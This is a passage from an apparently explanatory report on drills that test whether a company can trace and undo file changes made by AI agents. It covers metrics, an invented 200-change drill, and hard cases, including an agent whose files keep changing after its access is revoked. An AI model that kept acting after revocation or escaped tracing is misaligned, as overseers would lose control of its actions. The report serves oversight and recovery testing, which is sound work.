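| Share correctly restored | Files that match the answer key ÷ files that needed recovery | Check names, locations and permissions as well as contents |
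| Share of later work preserved | Later edits and new files that survive ÷ all that people made | Include files the agent never touched |
| Time to recover | From the start of recovery to the check of the last file | Also record when half the files were back |

For a file that someone edited after the agent, the key should contain the earlier text with that person's edit.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has a similar measure in its widely used list of security controls. A company restores a sample of its backups to a temporary location and divides the number that work by the number restored. CIS assumes that the company knows what a working restored backup looks like, which is the information the answer key provides. But the measure doesn't check whether a restore preserves later work, so a full restore of Ana's folder would have scored 100% despite erasing Ben's work.

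Bartock and colleagues warn that measuring a recovery can slow it down or give a false sense of success. Recovery times should therefore come from the logs, so that nobody has to stop to fill in a form. A team under pressure to recover quickly may also choose the full restore, so each recovery time should be reported with the share of later work that the recovery preserved.

### An invented drill with 200 changes

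Suppose agents make 200 changes, each to a different file and in a separate run. They make 50 through each of four routes: the harness's file tool, a shell command, a script the agent writes, and a cloud folder synchronised with a laptop. The investigators have four hours to trace the changes.

| Route | Right run | Wrong run | Unknown | Time to trace half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tool | 50 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes |
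| Shell command | 46 (92%) | 0 | 4 | 15 minutes |
| Generated script | 31 (62%) | 3 | 16 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Synchronised cloud folder | 12 (24%) | 9 | 29 | Not reached in 4 hours |
| All routes | 139 (69.5%) | 12 | 49 | |

The overall figure of 69.5% does not show that the investigators failed to trace three quarters of the changes made in the synchronised cloud folder. It also depends on the tester's decision to use each route equally often. If a company's agents made 70% of their changes with the file tool and 10% by each other route, the same tracing rates would give an overall figure of 88%. If they made 70% in synchronised cloud folders and 10% by each of the others, it would be 42%. The company should report each route separately and, if it wants a single figure, weight the routes by how often its agents use them.

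Suppose the company had collected the cloud service's log, which named only the employee and the synchronisation program, but not the laptops' logs. The investigators could usually find the run by its time if only one agent was active, but they sometimes guessed when several were, which produced the nine wrong answers. The remedy is to collect the laptops' logs and repeat this part of the drill. Until the repeat succeeds, the company could keep its agents out of synchronised folders.

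The failure to trace changes also affected the recovery. Colleagues had later edited 40 of the changed files, once each, and 31 of those edits survived (77.5%). The other nine were in files whose changes nobody had traced. Without a record of the version the agent had left, the investigators could not merge the changes, so they restored those files from the snapshot, which erased the later edits. Three other files came back with the wrong permissions. The investigators therefore restored 188 of the 200 files correctly (94%).

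### How much 50 out of 50 proves

The perfect score for the file tool doesn't show that the company can trace every change made with it. If the true miss rate is p and the changes are independent, the chance of tracing all 50 is:

(1 − p)^50

With a miss rate of 6%, the drill still has a 4.5% chance of producing a perfect score, and with 5%, the chance is about 8%. At 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out only miss rates that would produce one less than 5% of the time, so the true rate could be almost 6%. If a company's agents make 5,000 changes a day with the file tool, as many as 300 a day could be untraceable.

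Surgeons use the same calculation for complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) put the upper limit on the complication rate at about 3/n after n operations without a complication, provided n is more than 30. For 50 changes without a miss, the limit is 3/50, or 6%. A statistics note from the University of York uses a stricter convention, with a 2.5% chance instead of 5%, which gives a limit of about 7%. Under the 3/n rule, lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 changes without a miss.

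The calculation also assumes that one miss does not make another more likely, which is why each change in the drill is made in a separate run. If one script deleted 50 files, the investigators would probably trace all the deletions or none, so the result would be closer to one trial than to 50.

### Hard cases

The drill should also include situations in which the records or the recovery are likely to fail. These results should be kept separate from the 200, because a few failures would hardly change the combined average.

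| Case | How to set it up | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion through a link | Link the test folder to a second test folder, and have an agent delete files through the link | The report lists the second folder as undamaged, or the recovery restores the link but not the files |
| Two sub-agents writing one file | Have both edit the same document within a minute, from one harness process | The report attributes both edits to the last sub-agent that wrote |
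| Human edits between the agent's edits | Have the agent edit a file, a person correct it, and the agent edit it again | The recovery erases the correction, or the report attributes it to the agent |
| Interrupted log | Stop one log for five minutes during a run | Nobody gets an alert, and the report treats the gap as a period without changes |
| Expired copy | Set the test folder's retention to one hour, and start the recovery after two | The software restores an older version or an empty file and reports success |
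| Agent revoked in mid-run | Revoke its access after 100 of 200 moves | Files keep changing, or nobody can tell which moves finished |

The test with the expired copy should end in a clear statement that the file cannot be recovered. The investigators may be able to fill the gap in the interrupted log from another log, but they should explain in the report that they did so.

The test of revocation should measure the time between the administrator's command and the agent's last file change, since unexpired tokens and running scripts can both delay the stop. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 of them. Its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports a lack of confidence among them that they could stop an AI system quickly. A drill would show each company how long the stop takes on its own systems.

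### What surveys have measured

Most surveys ask people whether they could trace an agent's actions or recover from them, but don't have them try. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments, and 46% in only some. The article gives no sample size, and Strata, an identity company, commissioned the survey. Together, these groups make up 74% of respondents, close to the 69% in Baron's survey who agreed that they could trace an agent's actions. Many of those who agreed in Baron's survey may therefore have had only some of their company's systems in mind, much as the invented investigators did well with the file tool and badly with the cloud folder.

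Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents* cites a survey by Arkose Labs, a security vendor, in which 26% of respondents were very confident they could prove whether an AI agent had caused an incident. None of these surveys timed an actual trace, so they provide no benchmark for the second measure.

Rubrik (2026) surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. According to IT Brief UK, 88% said they could not roll back agents' actions without disruption. Rubrik sells a product for rolling back such actions. "Without disruption" is also a demanding standard, which Ana's administrator would not have met because he had to make the folder read-only.

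Dell's *Global Data Protection Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. Of 850 IT decision makers, 57% said their organisation had not contained the problem and recovered effectively in its last test or incident. Dell's *Resilience Debt* reports that organisations testing recovery at least monthly had a 55% success rate, compared with 35% for those that tested infrequently. Dell, which sells backup systems, attributes the difference to testing. But organisations that test monthly probably also have more staff and better equipment, so testing may explain only part of it.

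Keepit, another backup company, examined backup and recovery activity on its systems throughout 2025 instead of surveying its customers (Euro Security, *2026 Annual Data Report on SaaS Data Recovery*, 2026). SecurityBrief US reports that 90% of restores were downloads of a single file, and that major cloud and security outages did not lead to more recovery testing. Most of the practice these customers get is therefore very different from recovering 340 files while colleagues keep working. The data covers only Keepit's customers, who already pay for backup and may be more careful than other companies.

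Companies also seem to neglect testing the systems that hold their accounts and identities. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) quotes Keepit's finding that for every four companies running a yearly test on office applications, only one had tested its identity applications. Quest Software (2026), which sells security and data-management software, surveyed 650 IT and security leaders. Fewer than a quarter tested recovery of their identity systems every six months, and 24% never tested it. An investigator may need the identity system to match an identifier in the log to an agent, so the drill should include restoring a deleted agent's entry in a test directory.

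### When to repeat the drill

CIS recommends testing backup recovery at least quarterly, and gives a company a failing score if its last test was more than three months ago. It exempts organisations in its most basic group, which are usually small. Bartock and colleagues leave the frequency to each organisation. For a company whose agents change files every day, a full drill every quarter is a sensible minimum. Small differences between drills may be due to chance, so a rise in the cloud folder's score from 12 to 16 out of 50 would not by itself show that the records had improved.

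Some changes shouldn't wait for the next quarter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents under changes in their models, tools and access to resources. A shorter drill, with ten changes by each route and the relevant hard cases, should follow any of these:

- a new model, or a new version of the harness
- a new tool, MCP server or sandbox
- a change to the agent's account or permissions
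- a change to log settings, retention periods or the software that joins the logs
- a move to different storage, or a new version of the synchronisation program
- the first use of sub-agents or scheduled jobs

Ten changes are enough to find a log that has stopped working, but not to measure a low miss rate. Even if the investigators trace all ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

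A new model can make attribution worse even if the logging stays the same. Suppose the old model edited files one at a time with the file tool, while the new one tends to write a script that edits them all. In the invented drill, changes would then move from a route with 100% attribution to one with 62%. The harness should therefore alert the administrator whenever the model version in its log changes.
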